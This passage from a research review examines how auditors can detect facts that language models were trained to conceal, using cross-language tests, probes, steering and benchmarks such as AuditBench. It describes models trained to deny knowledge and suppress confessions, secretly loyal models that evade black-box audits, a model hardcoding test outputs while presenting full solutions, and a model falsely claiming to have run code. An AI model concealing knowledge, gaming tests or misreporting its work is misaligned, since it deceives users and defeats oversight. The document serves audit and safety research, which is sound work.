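Dingeto's experiments don't compare languages. Xiang and colleagues, who found that concealment trained in one language spreads unevenly to others, also trained models to say "I don't know" in several languages at once. They first taught Qwen2.5 7B about the invented authors in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They then trained it to deny knowing two of them and asked about those two in each language. The table shows how closely its answers matched the true ones, out of 100.

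| Languages of the "I don't know" training | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 92 |
| English | 7 | 92 | 50 | 78 | 43 |
| English, Chinese, Russian | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 17 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Once the model had been trained in all five languages, comparing its answers across languages would find nothing. Its answers about the authors it was supposed to remember scored only about one point lower than before in each language. Gemma 2 9B gave a similar result in a single run, with scores of 0 to 4 in the five languages.

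This is much cleaner than Skow and colleagues' result after training in six languages, probably in part because these models had a fluent replacement answer to give. The task was also easier because it covered 40 questions about two authors and the test reused the training questions. The scores therefore show uniform concealment across languages but don't cover other wordings or tasks.

### Where the suppression sits

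Xiang and colleagues gave a model the same questions before and after the training and compared its internal states layer by layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. The states stayed nearly the same through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later layers, where the model turns its internal representation into words. Similarity fell somewhat more for Chinese than for the other languages.

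Another experiment suggests that the middle layers represent the facts in a form that several languages share. A model that had learned about the authors in English scored only 11 when the researchers asked questions in German and it answered in German. When they asked in German but told it to answer in English, the score rose by 61 points. The model could evidently retrieve the facts from a German question but had difficulty expressing them in German.

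Xiang and colleagues also checked whether the "I don't know" training had returned the model to its state before it learned about the authors. The trained model's internal states remained clearly different from the original model's, and the researchers took this as a sign that the knowledge was still there. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original model had never seen any of the 200 authors, while the trained one was still supposed to know 198 of them. A fairer comparison would use a model that had learned about those 198 but had never seen the other two.

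García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the signals behind political refusals in Qwen3 models are strongest in the deeper layers. They also found that models that refuse most sensitive questions still contain substantial knowledge about those topics.

### Reversing the suppression

If the fact survives in the middle layers and something later blocks it, cancelling the block should bring the fact back. Xiang and colleagues tested this with steering, which adds or subtracts a chosen list of numbers from a model's internal states while the model answers.

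They had to find the right list without using the hidden facts. They took a copy of the model from before the suppression and trained it to deny knowing some other authors. The average difference between this copy's states and the original's, on English questions about those other authors, gave a suppression direction *g* for each layer. In the model they wanted to test, they then changed the state *h* in a few consecutive layers:

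*h*′ = *h* − *α*‖*h*‖*g*

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of the state *h*, *g* has length 1, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. The English tests on Qwen use an *α* of 0.5, which makes the correction large, at half the length of *h*.

Steering recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. For a model whose English score had fallen from 93 to 3, recovering half the loss would bring it back to about 48. Steering along random directions at the same strength also recovered a little, perhaps by disturbing the suppression, but the gains were much smaller and less consistent.

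The steering direction came from questions about other authors, so any correct details that reappeared must already have been in the weights. The same reasoning applies to the training on unrelated honesty data, but steering is stronger evidence because it doesn't change the weights.

A direction derived from English questions also recovered facts in the other four languages. With a direction derived from Chinese questions, recovery in Qwen ranged from 38% in Russian to 68% in English. The suppression therefore seems to work similarly across languages. It also isn't limited to "I don't know" training, since steering recovered 51% to 69% of the facts, depending on the language, in Gemma models that had unlearned them with NPO.

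All these figures are upper bounds, because the researchers chose the strength and the layers that worked best on the facts they were trying to recover. An auditor could tune the method that way only if they already knew the answers, and would then have to repeat the procedure on a model that never learned the facts, to check that tuning alone doesn't produce correct answers.

### Suppression in many languages

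These results suggest that a model might conceal 1989 in every language and still represent it internally. If the languages share one representation of the event and each additional round of training mainly changes how the model puts it into words, the developer can suppress the answers in one language after another while the fact stays in the middle layers. Dingeto's probe would be well suited to detecting it there, because recognition in Gemma was at the baseline in the early layers, reached 0.85 at layer 24 of 43, and fell back towards the baseline near the output.

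But this is an extrapolation, because the layer measurements come from models trained to forget in one language, and Xiang and colleagues report no separate steering result for the model trained in all five. Training in many languages might change the shared layers, since altering one shared representation could be easier than altering five ways of expressing it. The researchers also acknowledge that facts from a model's original training may respond differently from facts added by fine-tuning.

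The two studies also seem to disagree about NPO. Dingeto found almost no recognition in Qwen after it, while Xiang and colleagues recovered more than half of the facts in Gemma. One possible explanation is that Dingeto's model had unlearned whole fields of hazardous science, while Xiang and colleagues' models had unlearned only facts about two authors. Dingeto also notes that the unlearned models he took from other researchers had forgotten more than intended. The tests differ too, and steering might recover a fact that a fixed recognition direction misses. Neither study ran the other's test on its own models. Doing so would show whether NPO erases facts when applied heavily and only hides them when applied lightly.

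### Knowledge, common opinion or sensitivity

A probe can score well for the wrong reason. In one of Dingeto's checks, a probe on two-option questions was right 98.5% of the time, but only because it detected which answer the model was about to give and picked the other, which is always the true one when the model lies. The probe's accuracy fell to chance when he fitted it on honest answers and tested it on deceptive ones. The recognition direction passed the same check. He used more than two options partly to rule out this shortcut.

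Dingeto also tested whether the model uses the recognition direction. When he added it to the internal states for a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The recognition direction therefore influences the answer but usually doesn't decide it. He couldn't show that the model needs this direction.

This doesn't settle whether the probe reads what the model believes or which answer people most often give. On ordinary questions the two coincide, because the true answer is usually also the most common one in the training text. The text of the options alone can't explain the multiple-choice results. For the model with the trigger phrase, a text-only method identified 30% of the hidden answers, while the probe identified 82%. The difference was much smaller on open trivia questions, where the text-only method identified 68% and the probe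 74%. Dingeto points out that the right answer to such a question is also the one most closely related to it, so he doesn't base his claim on that comparison.

On political questions, the true answer can differ from the common one. A model trained mainly on state media may recognise the official account as correct. If it also gives that account, *D* is correctly zero, because the model isn't withholding anything. A model trained on both versions might recognise the killings as what foreign sources report without treating the report as true. An auditor could hardly call its denial a lie, but the model would still be withholding a fact from the user, so concealment is easier to establish than lying.

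Hollinsworth and colleagues address the belief problem more directly. They define a knowing falsehood by what the model believes, so a true statement can count as one. If a model believed the official account but was trained to say that soldiers killed protesters, a perfect lie probe would flag that true statement. An auditor would still need an outside source to know what happened.

A probe might also respond to how sensitive an option is. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes four models that answered politically sensitive questions in Chinese very differently. One produced propaganda in 94% of its answers, while another was accurate in 88%. Yet in all four, a simple probe could tell sensitive prompts from ordinary ones with 94% to 99% accuracy. The probe results show that all four models detected the topic, but they are little help in determining which facts the models had learned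 or how they would answer.

High accuracy isn't always meaningful either. Frank notes that probes can reach 100% even when the labels are random, because a model's internal state contains so many numbers that a classifier can fit any small set of labels. To tell real probes from spurious ones, he left one political category out of the training and tested on it. Probes trained on the real labels kept 91% to 100% accuracy on the new category, while those trained on random labels fell to chance.

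In a recognition test, the choice of options can reduce this risk. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* has a ready-made set for Tiananmen, which pairs the true statement about military force with false statements that the gathering was a patriotic celebration, that the soldiers brought humanitarian aid, and that negotiations resolved the protests. These false options work well for measuring whether a model favors the official line. In a recognition test they could mislead, because a censor would object only to the true statement. If censorship training taught the model to react to such statements, the probe might single out the true one for that reason. Four dates for the Goddess of Democracy are about equally sensitive, so a high score for 30 May is better evidence that the model has learned the date.

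The same work used an 8B model's output probabilities to score true statements against false ones. The true statement about military force scored 17.96 higher than the false ones, but a true statement that censors remove references to the massacre in mainland China scored 17.56 lower. An auditor who tested only one of these statements would get the wrong idea of how the model treats the other.

### What an auditor needs

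The recognition score requires access to internal states and a list of candidate answers that includes the true one. An auditor can use it to confirm a suspicion about 1989, but not to work out which event to investigate. Auditing competitions test that broader ability by having teams with different tools look for the same hidden behaviour. *D* also requires a version of the model from before the concealment training, because Dingeto calibrates the direction on that version. Some developers of open-weight models publish one, but companies that offer only a chat service usually don't. Steering also requires this earlier version, and a second model trained to suppress other facts in a similar way.

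The evidence is still thin. Dingeto is the sole author of his study. He trained several of the concealing models only once, and his cleanest erasure result comes from a single run. His strict rule for counting a question as known also excludes facts the model knows less firmly, which probably makes the task easier. Xiang and colleagues tested two models. Neither study includes an experiment on political facts. Dingeto also warns that a developer who knows the probe can train a model to defeat it.

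A high recognition score for several equally sensitive details would be good evidence that a model holds the facts it denies. A low score is harder to interpret, because erased facts and facts the model never learned both leave nothing to recognise. A low score can also come from a badly prepared probe. In Gemma 3, a few very large numbers in the internal states obscured the rest, and recognition rose from 0.389 to 0.735 after Dingeto rescaled them. An auditor should first check that the probe works on neutral facts the model states openly.

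Comparing the released model with an earlier version can help resolve the remaining ambiguity. If the probe detects knowledge of 30 May in the earlier version but not in the released one, later training has either removed that knowledge or made it undetectable to the probe. If the probe detects it in neither version, but works on neutral facts in both, the model probably never learned the date, and the auditor should look for the cause in the training data.

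## How black-box and white-box audits compare in practice

If a probe can pick out a date that a model denies knowing, auditors who can look inside the model should do better than those who can only question it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues this more generally. At the time, companies that allowed outside audits of their closed models mostly let auditors send prompts and read replies.

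Several of Casper and colleagues' arguments apply directly to censorship. A model accepts so many possible inputs that no finite set of questions can rule out a failure without further assumptions. An auditor who can only ask questions also can't tell whether an answer comes from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, as happens when a model is trained to conceal in every language and phrasing. An auditor with the weights can study the model's internal states and fine-tune it to bring out knowledge that earlier training suppressed. Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and older versions of the weights.

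These arguments are about what each kind of access makes possible. Researchers have since begun to measure how often auditors with more access find what they are looking for.

### An audit of 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, some invent citations about AI safety, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

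The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training half of the models on example conversations that show it and the other half on invented documents that describe the model as having it. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers added concealment training. They had a separate language model play a model with the hidden behaviour while another pressed it for a confession. They then removed any admission from the first model's replies and trained the target model on the rewritten replies. For half of the models, the training also marked the original confessions as wrong answers, and these models confessed less often.

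The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned its own investigation and chose which tools to use. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the target, and in each trial it had at most one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the trial counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 trials for every combination of model and tool.

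| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format, many prompts at once | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's message, many prompts at once | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the start of the reply, many prompts at once | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, one prompt at a time | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
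| Internal states pushed toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and returned all of the target's replies together. Without the second model, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat.

The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same concealment training, success stayed at about 34%. With the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

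How the researchers trained a model affected audit success more than most of the tools did. Average success across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger concealment training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A censored model is probably closer to that group, because developers can use example answers to teach it what to withhold and then train it not to reveal that information.

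### Why the black-box tools came out ahead

The best black-box tool owes its lead almost entirely to the models trained on documents. Text completion with many prompts succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of trials in the two document-trained groups. All four groups are the same size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when it continues a text. This can't fully explain the method's success, though, because text completion also worked well on the censored models that Casademunt and colleagues tested.

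The comparison is also only between tools, so it doesn't measure the value of having access to the weights. An auditor with the weights can use every black-box tool as well as the white-box ones. Someone auditing through a chat service often can't use even all the black-box tools, because the service may not let them write the start of a reply or turn off the chat format.

Some of the white-box tools failed because the agent used them badly. Models pushed toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time pursuing these false leads. The agent also sometimes neglected useful tools, both black-box and white-box. In two thirds of the trials where it could use text completion one prompt at a time, it never did. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same evidence.

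One method that needs the weights has done better than the black-box tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of one model, each with a different known behaviour. They then trained a small set of extra weights that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. With these weights attached to the AuditBench models, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method and 44% for the best of the earlier white-box tools. The 59% isn't comparable with the 58.0% in the table, because the rival tools scored differently in the two studies. One possible reason is that Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the training data for half of their models, retrained them and repeated the experiments.

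Every model in AuditBench hides something, so these success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse an honest model. This matters because the agent makes ten guesses per trial, and an auditor who reports ten suspicions about a commercial model, at most one of them correct, hasn't established much.

### Searching for a behaviour and testing a suspicion

These results are consistent with the success of probes on particular facts, because the two kinds of study set different tasks. Dingeto's recognition test starts with a question and a list of possible answers, and measures which answer the model recognises. The AuditBench agent isn't told at the start whether the problem concerns politics, flattery or computer code. Its white-box tools for reading internal states described whatever stood out while the model answered 50 general questions.

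One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results and presenting it as a full solution. A white-box tool detected internal features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behaviour. The auditing agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against evidence but hard to generate the right one from many possibilities. An auditor checking for censorship of a known topic, such as Tiananmen Square in 1989, already has the hypothesis.

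Even searching a list of candidate facts requires a more accurate test than checking a single suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe flags 90% of the facts a model conceals and 5% of those it doesn't. If an auditor thinks there is an even chance that the model conceals a particular fact, a positive result raises that probability to about 95% (0.90/0.95). If the auditor instead tests 1,000 facts, of which the model conceals 10, the probe flags 9 of the concealed facts and about 50 others, so only about 15% of the flags are correct.

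Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much a prior suspicion helps an auditor. Their models secretly favoured one politician, but only in certain conversations. The researchers tried five black-box techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's reply, and varied how much the auditor knew in advance.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
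|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The same, plus when the loyalty shows | 0% |
| The same, plus whom the model favours, but not when it shows | 0–17% |

Knowing when the model showed its loyalty didn't help by itself. The auditor also had to know the politician's name, and even then most attempts failed. The best result was 17% (5 of 30 replies to direct questions), so the true rate could be from about 7% to 34%. The 0% results are more certain because they recur for every technique and every model.

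Auditors who suspect a particular loyalty also need a control. When auditors knew both the politician and the circumstances, the smallest model looked loyal in 40% of automated audits, but the same model without the secret training looked loyal in 70%. Even without that training, the model sometimes encourages an extreme user, whichever politician the user supports. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the five techniques on the middle-sized model with four other politicians' names. They detected apparent loyalty 18% of the time for the real name and 4% to 8% for the others. Asking about Gwangju provides the same kind of control in a censorship audit.

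An auditor with no specific suspicion could try every combination of name and circumstance, but with 50 politicians, 20 sets of circumstances and 20 audits for each combination, the search would take 20,000 audits. Auditors of censored models can reduce the number of candidates before testing starts by using lists of banned topics and methods such as the one Rager and colleagues used to make a model list its own banned topics.

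Lamerton and Roger used no white-box methods on the models, so their results don't show that internal access would have exposed the loyalty. They note that the behaviour appeared less reliably in the automated audits than in their own test conversations, which may have made it harder to catch.

### Using fine-tuning to test a suspicion

Auditors can use fine-tuning to test for a suspected behaviour without knowing what triggers it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with fewer updated weights than a model that doesn't.

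The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.6 35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Training only 5% of the trainable weights brought this behaviour to 64% of the level that full training produced. Two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to find in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, stayed at 0%. The method depends on training the right share of the weights, because a model can learn almost anything when all of them can change and almost nothing when too few can. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench-type models from the model they came from, although the researchers had chosen those seven for showing their behaviours clearly.

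An auditor could train a model suspected of censorship on examples of denying well-documented events and see whether it learns faster than a reference model. Faster learning would suggest a hidden tendency to deny such events. It wouldn't show that the model has learned what happened in 1989, since a developer could train the same tendency into a model that had never learned the facts. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit or tested it on censorship.

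### Planted behaviours can flatter the tools

Most of this evidence comes from model organisms, and how researchers build them affects how well white-box tools work on them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to show harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched the models so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every training method. White-box tools still did much better on some models than on others. They often did worst when the researchers had mixed the quirk into an ordinary stage of training, or had trained the model on answers from another model that already had the quirk.

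A developer who builds censorship into normal fine-tuning may therefore leave less for an auditor to read in the model than most model organisms suggest. The models in this study had about a billion weights and were not trained to deny anything, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a large censored model.

Black-box results also depend on how the model was trained. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with planted biases and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its bias and how often a black-box audit succeeded. Training a model to conceal in every language and phrasing is meant to remove those statements.

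*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested white-box tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 answers, because the function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". With neutral names, it made the mistake once in 30. The researchers gave a language model a conversation like this and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools that read internal states didn't improve the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier auditing experiments.

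The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included the cause only 0.6% of the time. Finding the cause of a behaviour is a different problem from finding out whether a model holds a fact, and much of the useful evidence was already in the conversation. Still, the results suggest that an auditor who finds "protest" and "refusal" in a model's internal states shouldn't assume that one caused the other.

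Casademunt and colleagues also tested a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal states into many labeled features, on real censored models. Most of the features reflected words already in the text, and the researchers found no good evidence that the tool helped bring out hidden facts. The larger Qwen3 model also graded its own answers better than their probe did. So when auditors already have a suspicion to check, asking the model directly can also work better than white-box methods, at least while the model still grades honestly.

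### What each level of access permits

The options for testing the question about 1989 depend on which of four kinds of access the auditor has. An earlier checkpoint is a version of the model saved before some of its training.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Compare languages, wordings and tasks; compare the answers with those of reference models | Whether a filter or the model withholds the fact; whether a uniformly silent model holds it |
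| Published weights | Test without the provider's filter; continue raw text; fine-tune on unrelated data; read and change internal states | Whether the service gives the same answers; whether a fact that no test finds was erased or never learned |
| Earlier checkpoint | Calibrate a recognition probe; find a steering direction; check whether the model once held the fact | Whether later training erased the fact or hid it too well for the tests |
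| Training data | Look for accounts of 1989 and for examples that teach denial | Whether the model learned what the data contained |

Auditors with white-box access still need to test the hosted service. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it shows how the system behaves in practice. The service may differ from the published weights because the provider can run a newer version, add hidden instructions or put a filter around the model. Rounding the weights can also change the model's answers. Rager and colleagues found that a compressed model refused questions that the full version answered.

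An auditor with access to both the downloaded model and the service should therefore put the same questions to each. If the downloaded model describes the killings and the service doesn't, one of these differences is the likely cause. If both deny knowledge of the killings, the auditor can run the white-box tests on the downloaded copy, but the results apply to the service only as far as the two models match.

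Some developers offer more than chat access without releasing their models' weights. A company that sells fine-tuning lets customers train a model on the company's servers, so an auditor could try training it on unrelated honesty data. Casper and colleagues proposed an interface that would run any analysis an auditor requests but prevent copying of the weights. They also suggested letting auditors work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. These arrangements protect trade secrets, but they require cooperation, which a developer who has trained a model to hide facts has little reason to offer.

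An earlier checkpoint is especially useful against uniform concealment, because it can show that the model learned the censored facts even if the final model never reveals them. But the checkpoint must predate the concealment training. When Shenoy and colleagues used a starting model that already had the hidden behaviour, the share of answers that described it correctly fell from 22–26% to 8–10% for two behaviours. Developers often publish a base model, the version from before fine-tuning, but it can't reveal facts that they filtered out of its training text.

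Training data can show what a developer was trying to do more directly than any test of the model can. A set of examples that answers questions about 1989 with "I have no record" in six languages would be strong evidence of deliberate concealment. Finding such examples in a large dataset is a separate problem. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random conversations from their training data for how concerning they were. When an eighth of the data was planted, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were planted. But a random sample of 100 should contain 12 or 13 planted conversations, so the rating model probably gave most of them a lower rating. When about 3% of the data was planted, 1 of the 3 conversations with the highest rating was planted.

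The planted conversations encouraged extreme and harmful acts, so they stand out to a reader. A polite denial of knowledge would look much less alarming, so an auditor looking for censorship should search by topic and check what the answers leave out.
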